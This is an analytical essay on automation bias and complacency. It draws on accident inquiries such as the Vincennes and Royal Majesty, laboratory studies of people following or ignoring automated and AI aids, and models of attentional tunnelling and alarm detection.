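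If stress narrows attention, stressed people can be expected to keep up the task they consider most important and neglect the rest. Captain Rogers fits this well, since he kept his screen on the gunboats while an aircraft approached. The *Vincennes*'s tactical information coordinator does not, because he was concentrating on the aircraft. Narrowed attention could explain why he overlooked its altitude, but not why he reported that it was descending.

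People can also become fixated without much stress. The Eastern Air Lines crew spent several minutes on a light bulb and sounded calm to the controller. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander, who study attention in the cockpit, defined attentional tunnelling without mentioning stress. They define it as keeping attention on one source of information, explanation or goal for longer than is optimal, given the harm expected from neglecting the others. To apply this definition, someone has to work out what the optimal time would have been.

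### Recognition

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. A commander usually recognised a fire as a familiar type and so knew what to expect and what to do. He imagined carrying out that action and, if he foresaw no problem, went ahead. This method is fast and often very good, but it depends on recognising the type correctly.

Klein and his colleagues later wrote that when a new fact does not fit the story, a person can question the story or keep it and explain the fact away. Enbridge's staff explained away the low pressure by attributing it to oil that had drained out of the pipe overnight.

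General Crist quoted a similar explanation, apparently from the Navy's medical officers, in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report on the *Vincennes*. The coordinator had no doubt that he was tracking an F-14, and in such a state "the mind may reject incongruent data". This goes further than Klein's account. Enbridge's staff read their figures correctly but misjudged what they meant, whereas the coordinator reported the wrong figures.

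Explaining evidence away is often sensible, as with a single leak alarm when most such alarms are false. Repeated alarms may not add much if one harmless cause would produce them all. The mistake at Marshall was to keep the harmless explanation after a different kind of evidence arrived.

If Klein is right, these errors should last longest when the early cues fit a familiar pattern and people can easily explain away the later ones. Experience supplies both the patterns and the explanations. This would explain why extra time alone helped so little at Marshall.

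| Explanation | When errors should be most common | What happens to contrary evidence | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Several tasks compete and the aid has long been reliable | People do not look at it, or look without taking it in | People with one task miss as many failures as people with several |
| Trust | People think the aid is better than it is | They think it is not worth consulting | Reliance stays the same when trust changes and the workload does not |
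| Stress | Danger or time pressure is high | It belongs to a task they have stopped attending to | Stress harms the main task and the side tasks equally |
| Recognition | Early cues fit a familiar but wrong pattern | They see it and explain it away | Contrary evidence is just as persuasive after people settle on a story as before |

### When a check is worth its cost

All four explanations can describe people who check too little, but checking takes time, and skipping it is sometimes sensible. Suppose a plant operator gets a report from an automated aid and can compare it with his gauges. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

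| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Time the check takes | 20 seconds |
| Chance that the report is wrong | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that the check catches a wrong report | 80% |
| Time lost if a wrong report gets through | 2 hours, or 7,200 seconds |

The average saving from a check is the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the loss if it gets through. Here that is 1/200 × 0.8 × 7,200, or 28.8 seconds. The check takes 20 seconds, so it is worth doing.

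If the manufacturer improves the aid so that only one report in 400 is wrong, the check saves 14.4 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes, so the operator is better off skipping it. The break-even point is about one wrong report in 288. An operator who skips the check will act on every wrong report the aid produces, and an investigator might well call him complacent, but on these figures he has made the right choice.

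A heavy workload has a similar effect. Suppose the operator is so busy that each second of checking takes the equivalent of two seconds from his other work. The 20-second check then takes the equivalent of 40 seconds and is not worth doing even when one report in 200 is wrong. According to the attention account, busy people will check less, and this example shows that they may sometimes be right to. But if a wrong report would waste 200 hours instead of two, a check that takes only 20 seconds from other work is worth doing even when only one report in 28,800 is wrong.

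Checks can also lead people to override a machine that is right. If the operator wrongly rejects the report after 1% of checks on correct reports, and loses ten minutes each time, the average saving falls from 28.8 to about 23 seconds. At 2%, it falls to about 17 seconds and the check is no longer worthwhile.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have compared their two navigation systems quickly and would very likely have caught the error. They risked losing the ship if they missed it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also faced high stakes, but their IFF query was unlikely to catch the error, and a longer check meant waiting while a possible missile approached.

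### The chance that an aircraft is an F-14

The operator in the example knew how often his aid was wrong. In real operations, people often have to estimate this from a base rate, and there may be several to choose from. Fogarty's report for the US Department of Defense contains figures for at least three base rates that the crew of the *Vincennes* could have applied to the aircraft approaching them.

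Suppose an operator sees a cue, such as a military IFF reply, that is 50 times more likely to appear for an F-14 than for an airliner. The figure of 50 is an assumption, and would be correct if half of all F-14s produced the cue and a stray reply made it appear for one airliner in 100. The operator multiplies the odds before the cue by 50 to get the new odds that the aircraft is an F-14 rather than an airliner.

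| Aircraft counted | Odds before the cue, military to civil | Chance of a military aircraft after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| All Iranian military aircraft and airliners that US ships challenged, 2 June to 2 July 1988 | 125 to 2 | Over 99.9% |
| Only the F-14s and airliners among them | 7 to 2 | Over 99% |
| Departures from Bandar Abbas | 8 to 80 (partly assumed) | 83% |
| F-14s challenged in about two weeks, against more than 1,000 commercial flights a week | Roughly 1 to 300 | About 14% |
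| The same, with 1,775 commercial flights a week | Roughly 1 to 500 | About 9% |

The same cue can therefore mean near certainty or a chance of about one in ten, and neither extreme is a good guide. US ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked threatening, so airliners are rare in that count. An operator who starts from that count and then adds the suspicious features of the aircraft in front of him may count the same evidence twice.

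The count of all traffic errs in the other direction, since it includes airliners flying high above the Gulf on routes that did not come near Iran, and Fogarty found these airliners relatively easy to identify. It also leaves out any F-14s that no ship challenged. The figure of 1,775 comes from the week ending 13 July, after the *Vincennes* had shot down Flight 655, so traffic may have changed by then.

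Departures from Bandar Abbas seem the most relevant, because the aircraft had just taken off from there. The report lists eight F-14 patrols from the airfield between 25 June and 2 July, and ten civil flights scheduled for 3 July. Assuming there were also ten civil flights on each of the eight earlier days, airliners outnumbered F-14s by ten to one. After the cue, the odds are five to one that the aircraft is an F-14.

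The ten listed flights may represent fewer than ten take-offs, because some share a flight number and departure time. Only Flight 655 was going abroad, which makes an aircraft heading out over the Gulf more likely to be an F-14. But Flight 655 was due to leave that morning, which makes an airliner more likely.

Later evidence should change the odds again. Suppose the operator sends another query and gets only a civil reply, and this result is ten times as likely from an airliner as from an F-14. Odds of five to one for an F-14 then become two to one against. The recognition account predicts that people will often fail to adjust the odds this second time, because they have already decided what the aircraft is.

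Whether to fire depends on these percentages, how many people might die in each case, and how much longer the captain can wait. A 14% chance of an attack could easily justify warning an aircraft and tracking it closely, but it may not justify firing.

### Complacency and the best rate of checking

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have checked. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because a person watching several machines cannot look at them all at once, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. Moray called monitoring at the best rate "eutactic" and monitoring more often than that "sceptical".

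The pump controller in the earlier example fails once a week and floods the room ten minutes later. If it fails at a random time, and a 20-second check always reveals a failure, an operator who checks every ten minutes will catch every failure before the room floods. This takes 1,008 checks, or 5.6 hours, a week, so it is worthwhile only if a flood does more harm than losing 5.6 hours of work.

An operator who checks once an hour spends a sixth as much time checking as one who checks every ten minutes and catches a sixth as many failures, so both break even at the same flood cost. If floods are expensive enough to justify hourly checks, they also justify checks every ten minutes, and if they are not, the operator should not check at all.

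If the controller instead fails only once in ten weeks, checking is worthwhile only when a flood would waste more than 56 hours. The best rate is then still once every ten minutes. In this example, reliability determines whether checking is worthwhile but not how often to check, which depends on the time before the flood.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports a similar result for a flight simulation. Its model assigns a penalty to the way participants divide their attention between several tasks, one of them automated. The best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, participants with constantly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty by this measure, at least part of the time.

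This partly meets Moray and Inagaki's demand, because it compares people with an explicit optimum. The optimum still depends on how the researchers chose to weigh the consequences. In an experiment they can tell participants how heavily a missed failure counts, but an airline or a navy would have to put a value on lives and on the other work its crews neglect while they check.

### Do the terms explain anything?

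In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the broader criticism that complacency was a "folk model", an everyday idea that researchers had adopted as if it were a scientific explanation. An investigator's claim that a pilot missed a fault because he was complacent is circular if the only sign of his complacency is that he missed the fault.

Dekker and Hollnagel argued that terms such as complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things that researchers can measure. NASA's incident-reporting system, for example, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, so an investigator would then have to measure self-satisfaction. They also thought that no observation could prove such explanations wrong, and that people applied them to situations they were never meant to cover.

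Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had proposed the four stages of automation, replied in 2008 by defending the related concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that researchers can measure all three separately from performance, using behaviour, questionnaires and physiological signals such as heart rate. For instance, two pilots may fly equally well while one works much harder and has less capacity left for an emergency. Theories that use these concepts also make predictions that experiments can contradict.

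The reply is convincing for workload and trust. If researchers measure trust before an aid fails and find that it predicts who will notice the failure, they have learned something they could not have learned from the failure alone. Skitka's results show that such predictions can be wrong, which answers the charge that they are untestable.

It is less convincing for complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's main example but not one of the three concepts in the reply. Researchers can measure how often people look at a gauge, and can show that people look less often, or miss more faults, when a computer is helping. But without an estimate of how often people should look, this shows only that they behave differently with automation, and looking less often may be a sensible use of their time.

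Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies most strongly to accident reports. The NTSB could establish that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* never compared their two navigation systems. Calling the officers complacent explains little more, unless someone can also say why they did not compare the systems and when other crews are likely to do the same. Fogarty's diagnosis of scenario fulfilment has the same weakness. He had good evidence that the coordinator expected an attack, but his main evidence that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data was the false report that the distortion was meant to explain.

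## Experiments on following an automated aid

Psychologists first measured complacency in the laboratory about a decade before Dekker and Hollnagel criticised the term. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 volunteers flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on course by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

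For one group, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, high for some people and low for others. For the other group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine had become much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. According to Parasuraman's later review with Manzey, people noticed 33% of the missed malfunctions with the constant routine and 82% with the varying one.

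When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures easily, regardless of how the routine behaved. The attention theory predicts this, since no other task was competing for their attention. Trust alone has a harder time explaining it, because people with one task had as much reason to trust the routine as people with three.

### The same task with and without an aid

Everyone in that experiment had the automatic routine, so the results could not show how they would have done without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in 1999, with the 80 students who watched gauges and a map while steering. Students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to report than those without it, and on average they followed most of its wrong instructions.

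Students differed a great deal. Skitka reports commission errors for 39 of them. One followed none of the six wrong instructions, nine followed all six, and about three in five followed at least four.

Students with the aid steered no more accurately than students without it, and they found the experiment just as hard. If they spent less effort watching the gauges, their steering did not improve as a result. This counts somewhat against the idea that people neglect an automated task because other tasks need their attention.

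Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka summarises this the wrong way round, writing that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlation gives some support to the trust theory, although on average the students underrated the aid and obeyed it anyway. But Skitka asked for their estimates after the experiment, so students who kept checking the gauges may have rated the aid lower because they had caught more of its mistakes.

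Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map also made more errors of both kinds.

### When both readings are in plain view

A person can make a commission error because they didn't look at the contrary evidence, or because they looked at it and preferred the computer. Skitka tried to separate the two by giving 70 other students a written problem in which they imagined flying a twin-engined airliner after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were and whether an airport was near.

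Overall, the students showed no preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, most of them followed it, whichever it was. The distance to the airport made no difference.

Students commonly sided with the computer in either about 12 or about six of the 18 choices. Skitka took this as a sign that some people prefer computers and others prefer gauges. The preference need not be strong, because the two sources were equally reliable in six of the choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source would side with the computer 12 times if they gave it every tie, and six times if they gave every tie to the gauges.

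Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to check, not because they see the contrary evidence and discount it. But her written problem included the information that participants would otherwise have had to check for themselves. It also gave each source's reliability as a number, which pilots seldom have in a real emergency.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the pilots flew simulated routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. While preparing for the flights, the pilots had been reminded that they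 could look for five other signs of a fire.

Almost all of them shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Many pilots explained their decision by recalling other signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls these "phantom" memories and thinks experience can make them more likely, because experienced pilots see what they expect to see. It is unclear from the pilots' recollections whether they misread their instruments during the flight or filled in the missing evidence later, when asked to justify the shutdown.

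The inquiry into the *Vincennes* had the same difficulty, because the crew remembered altitudes that the airliner reached only after the missile hit it. When there is no recording, a crew may sincerely tell investigators about checks that nobody made.

The false fire does not show how many pilots would have shut down an engine without the computer's message. Aviation Today cites a study by other researchers that made a similar comparison. In it, 75% of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper checklists.

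### Checking without noticing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, the student had to work out which part had failed and order the right repair. An aid named the fault for 42 of the students, and the other 14 worked without one. The computer logged every check the students made, so the study did not rely on anyone's memory.

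To check the aid, students clicked on a tank, valve or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or rule out most diagnoses. The students had practised for a whole session and passed a test. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it before ordering a repair.

The aid was right about the first 18 faults, and students using it ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% for those without it. The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

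While the aid was right, these students opened 93.5% of the readings each diagnosis required, so they were not complacent in the ordinary sense. Manzey and colleagues had worked out those readings in advance, which gave them the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. Over time, the students dropped only readings that were useful but unnecessary. The hardest faults were a partial exception. Checking them also required adjusting the system and watching the result, and students whose aid would carry out the whole repair often skipped that step.

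Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what the readings had shown.

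| | 56-student experiment | 88-student experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received the wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Followed it | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, had not opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, had opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |

Four of the five students in the bottom right-hand cell could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had needed.

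Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The students kept checking but had stopped thinking about the results. It is also possible that a few read the nitrogen flow correctly and then remembered the figure that the diagnosis implied, much as the pilots remembered signs of fire. This is less likely because the questions came within moments of the decision. The short viewing times in the 56-student experiment also suggest inattention, although four people is a small sample.

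The experiments support half of Skitka's conclusion. People who knew that the evidence contradicted the aid very rarely followed it. But more than half of those who made errors had already done all the checking that could be expected of them, so a rule requiring operators to open a second display would not have helped them.

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even on this one simulation. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it was 21% and 75%, and most of the people who erred in those studies had not checked the diagnosis properly. The share was low among the 88 students partly because half of them had already seen the aid fail once. Among the other half, nine of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis.

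Students did not follow the aid more often after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Of those who had never seen it fail, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. The attention theory predicts the opposite, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence against it.

### Advice from artificial intelligence

More recent experiments test advice from AI systems, often on much larger samples. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

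People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for military staff, a short introduction to AI might make over-reliance worse. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it did not test the effect of teaching them.

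Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated a more serious decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

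The participants were wrong to trust this robot, but they could not look at the image again to check its answer. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they had little information besides what the machine gave them. Switching to the machine's answer can be reasonable in that position. If a person is right 70% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the robot should be right in about 63% of the cases where they disagree. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was good at the task when nothing in the experiment had given them reason to think so.

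In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task, with access to evidence that could contradict them. Jacob Beck and colleagues required some of these people to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and this group accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, since finding an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

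Clinicians make the same kinds of error, although AI can still improve their results. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two in every 100 scans.

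Experience gives some protection against following wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

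A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

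Neither the mammography study nor the trial in Pakistan compares wrong advice with no advice. The difference in results between right and wrong advice includes the benefit of right advice, so it overstates the harm of wrong advice.

### Pooled estimates

Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in *Automation bias: a systematic review* (2012). Pooling results from clinical decision support, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice, with a plausible range of 11% to 44%. If doctors working alone were wrong in 20 cases out of 100, wrong advice would make them wrong in about 25.

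This effect is much smaller than in the student experiments. Manzey and colleagues' students were wrong 43% of the time with a wrong diagnosis and 7% without one, a sixfold increase. Trained people could nearly always do the students' task unaided, so almost every error was attributed to the aid. Doctors make many mistakes on hard cases without help, which leaves less room for wrong advice to add more.

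A later review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. People therefore lose some of an aid's value by following it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right.

Whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. Skitka's results allow a rough estimate. When her aid was right, it raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points. When it stayed silent, it raised the share of missed events by about 38 points. If its only failures were silences, the gains and losses would balance when it was right about 75% of the time:

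0.75 × 13 ≈ 0.25 × 38

The estimate assumes that students would behave the same way with a worse aid. It also mixes two scoring methods, because Skitka gave credit for any response to a silent event but only for correct responses to the rest. Still, it is close to the pooled result in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), where Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 20 studies and found that aids below about 70% reliability tended to leave people worse off than no aid.

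### Rejecting advice that is right

People can also do worse by ignoring a good aid. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult a chatbot scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it gained very little from a better source. However, those doctors had no way of knowing that the chatbot was better, and the researchers had written careful instructions for it when it worked alone.

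Seeing an algorithm make a single mistake can be enough to put people off using it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by asking people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

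Manzey and colleagues found that their students' trust also fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis at the start, and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after their trust recovered, these students still opened about 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Falling trust need not lead to disuse when the aid is easy to check, because people can look at the readings instead of rejecting the advice.

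Alarms are harder to handle because people often have to decide whether to respond before they can investigate. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. This is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because a person who responds to a random quarter of them will catch only a quarter of the real emergencies. It would be better to respond to all of them if missing an emergency would do serious harm, or to none if responding would do more harm than good.

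In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms hurt overall performance more than missed events did. False alarms affected how quickly people responded to alarms and also how closely they watched the raw data when no alarm was sounding, an effect one might expect from missed events instead. Making an alarm more sensitive after an accident, so that it misses nothing, may therefore lead operators to respond to it less, as Enbridge's controllers did with their leak alarms.

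### Students, stakes and rare failures

Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Manzey and colleagues paid their students €70, so mistakes had little consequence for either group. Pilots made the same errors in simulators, but they expect emergencies there and may accept a fire warning more readily than they would on an ordinary flight.

Skitka guaranteed that the gauges were always right, which makes it easy to tell who erred, but operators at work seldom have such a guarantee. When a computer and a gauge disagree, the gauge may be wrong, in which case following the computer is correct.

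The aids in these experiments failed far more often than most equipment in service. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in about an hour, while a pilot may fly for years without seeing a particular fault. People probably check a system less when it almost never fails, so the laboratory figures for missed failures could be too low. Researchers cannot easily test this, because each person can meet a first failure only once. Manzey and colleagues needed two days of each student's time to observe one response to a first failure. This is why much of the evidence about rare failures comes from groups of 14 or 22 people.

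## Experiments on fixation and on fitting data to a story

Pilots can miss a danger even when every instrument works properly. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, had eight airline pilots fly landing approaches in a simulated Boeing 727, through turbulence and poor visibility. The pilots used conventional instruments on some approaches and a head-up display, a sheet of glass at eye level that shows flight symbols over the view outside, on others. After many uneventful landings, an aircraft moved onto the runway ahead of them.

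Two of the eight pilots never saw the obstacle when they used the head-up display. The average response took 4.13 seconds with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. An airliner landing at 140 knots covers about 170 metres in the extra 2.38 seconds. But the same pilots kept to their flight path more accurately with the display. Although the information it showed was correct, it could not detect an aircraft on the runway.

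### How often pilots miss the unexpected

Eight pilots are too few to give a reliable miss rate. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 studies from realistic flight simulators. In each study, pilots faced an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near their path or a warning light on the panel. On average they missed 32% of these events.

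Some of the pilots had a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route on the instrument panel as a tunnel to steer through. Others had a head-up display, and some had neither.

| Events counted | Comparison | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| First unexpected event, outside the aircraft | With a highway-in-the-sky display, against without | 55% against 33% |
| All unexpected events outside the aircraft | With a head-up display, against without | 36% against 27% |
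| Events outside the aircraft | First of the experiment, against later ones | 50% against 23% |
| Events inside the cockpit | First of the experiment, against later ones | 41% against 41% |

The evidence that a display makes pilots miss unexpected events is clearest for the highway display. It is more mixed for head-up displays, because pilots who had one missed slightly fewer of the first unexpected events than pilots who did not (37% against 48%). That difference could be due to chance, or it could arise because some of the pilots without a head-up display were using a highway display, while none of the pilots with a head-up display were. An earlier review by Fadden, Wickens and Ververs in 2000 found that pilots using head-up displays did reliably worse with very rare events, although the displays helped with most tasks.

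Surprise seems to matter a great deal for events outside the aircraft. Pilots who had already met one unexpected event missed later ones less than half as often. The difference is again exaggerated, because more of the studies of first events used the highway display.

A conference paper by the same team, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), gives a miss rate of 26% without the highway instead of 33%, so pilots missed more events with the display in both versions. In the journal article, pilots missed more events inside the cockpit than outside it, while the figures in the conference paper show the reverse. The conference paper's conclusion matches the journal article, so the conference figures may be mislabelled.

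Wickens and colleagues had also hoped to use NTSB accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant accidents the pilots eventually noticed the problem, and the flight recordings seldom showed when. Experimenters can measure a miss rate in a simulator because they know exactly when the event began.

The highway display may still be worth buying despite a miss rate of 55%, because pilots rarely meet an aircraft on the runway but benefit from better guidance on every approach. An airline would have to compare the accidents that the guidance prevents with those that the lost attention causes, and the pooled studies measured only the second.

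### How researchers measure tunnelling

Wickens and Alexander define tunnelling so that a pilot is doing it only if he attends to one thing for longer than is optimal. Experimenters seldom calculate the optimum. They usually measure neglect instead, by recording whether a person misses a rare event and how much worse the person does at other tasks.

One missed event is weak evidence of tunnelling, because a third of the pilots without a highway display also missed the first event outside. The 22-point difference between pilots with and without the display is a better estimate of its effect. Researchers also have to decide in advance which displays are "compelling", or likely to hold attention. If they call a display compelling because pilots missed things while using it, they cannot explain the misses by saying the display was compelling.

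*A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment that avoids this circularity. Participants did several computer tasks at once. One task had either a compelling or a plain display, and was either easy or hard to keep stable. A rare event occurred at the end of the session. Difficulty drew attention away from the other tasks more than the compelling display did. Participants did worst overall, and responded worst to the rare event, when the task was both difficult and compelling.

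The ranking of the two causes depends on how hard the experimenter made the task and how striking the display was, so a more vivid display might have reversed it. But the result suggests that a dull object can hold a crew's attention if it poses an awkward problem, as the jammed light fitting did on Eastern Air Lines 401. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists fault-finding and complacency about automation among the conditions that produce tunnelling, along with head-up and three-dimensional displays.

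### Predicting misses from where pilots look

Wickens and colleagues also tested a computer model that predicts miss rates from eye movements. In the model, a simulated eye moves to a new place in the cockpit twice a second. It favours places that stand out, change often or matter to the pilot's task, and it avoids long movements. An unexpected event is then added, and the model counts a miss if the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds. The team ran the simulation a thousand times for each of six conditions. To represent the highway display, they raised the importance and rate of change assigned to the instrument that shows it.

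All six predictions came within 14 percentage points of the pooled miss rates, with a correlation of 0.73. This is a modest success, because there were only six points and the team had chosen the 7.5-second limit because it fitted the data well.

The model also treats looking at an event as noticing it, but the students in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues opened the right readings and failed to take them in. The assumption may be reasonable for a pilot looking down at a highway display. It is less convincing for a head-up display, where the symbols and the runway occupy the same part of the view, and none of the six conditions tested one.

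The team then used the model to predict how pilots would cope with future equipment. It predicted that a pilot watching a traffic display while dealing with an engine failure would miss 83% of surprising events outside. The team had represented the strain of the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's attention. The figure is therefore an estimate of how often a pilot would miss such events if the failure caused tunnelling, and is not evidence that it does.

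### Alarms that people do not hear

The Eastern crew did not mention the chime that sounded as they lost altitude, and other crews have also failed to respond to alarms, although a sound ought to be harder to miss than a light because nobody has to look at it. Investigators have usually supposed that such pilots heard the alarm and chose to ignore it. In a study of 14 pilots, *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, Labedan, Menant and colleagues considered another explanation called *inattentional deafness*, in which people fail to notice a sound because their attention is elsewhere. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, a simulator study with 28 pilots, presents its results as evidence for this explanation.

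In *The role of cognitive and perceptual loads in inattentional deafness*, 20 people guided one or two aircraft in a simplified air-traffic-control task while responding to visual messages concerning seven or 21 others. They also had to listen to a series of tones, ignoring the four in five that were ordinary and reporting the rest, which were alarms. They failed to report 28.76% of the alarms.

These people knew to expect frequent alarms, so surprise cannot explain why they missed them. But missing a tone had no consequences, and a cockpit alarm is usually more distinctive. The figure is better treated as evidence that busy people miss expected sounds than as an estimate for airline crews.

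A failure to report an alarm could also mean that someone heard it and then forgot or put off reporting it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have recorded the brain's electrical activity while pilots listened for alarms in a moving simulator and in a real aircraft. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* links missed alarms in real flight to a disturbance in the timing of brain signals. This favours inattentional deafness over a deliberate choice, since a pilot who decided to ignore an alarm would presumably have processed the sound normally first. The evidence is indirect, because the recordings cannot show what the pilot was aware of.

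The number of different sounds may matter too. *Busy and confused?*, an experiment with 60 people, varied both the mental load and the number of tones, because earlier evidence suggested that each could impair attention to sound. Enbridge used one sound for every alarm, so its controllers could not tell from the sound how urgent an alarm was. But a separate sound for each fault could make all of them harder to pick out.

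Training a pilot to trust alarms more would not help when he fails to hear one, because he did not miss it through distrust. The same is true in an alarm flood.

### The same evidence in a different order

Air-defence officers often notice all the evidence but still have to interpret it. Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested Patriot officers on the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, by giving them the same information about aircraft in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed both how the officers identified an aircraft and what they did about it. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports this effect in experienced personnel working alone and in pairs.

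In principle, the order in which facts arrive should not change a judgment if the order itself carries no information. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. It leaves the route assigned to friendly aircraft, which a hostile aircraft is three times as likely to do. It also sends a friendly IFF reply, which a friendly aircraft is six times as likely to do. Multiplying the odds gives two to one that the aircraft is friendly, whichever fact comes first.

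Now suppose that an officer completely explains away whichever fact he sees second. If he sees the IFF reply first, he decides that the pilot left the route to avoid a storm, and he stays at six to one for a friendly aircraft. If he sees the departure from the route first, he decides that an enemy has copied the IFF code, and he stays at three to one for a hostile aircraft. Both explanations are possible, and he reads the data correctly in each case, but he reaches opposite conclusions from the same two facts because he saw them in a different order.

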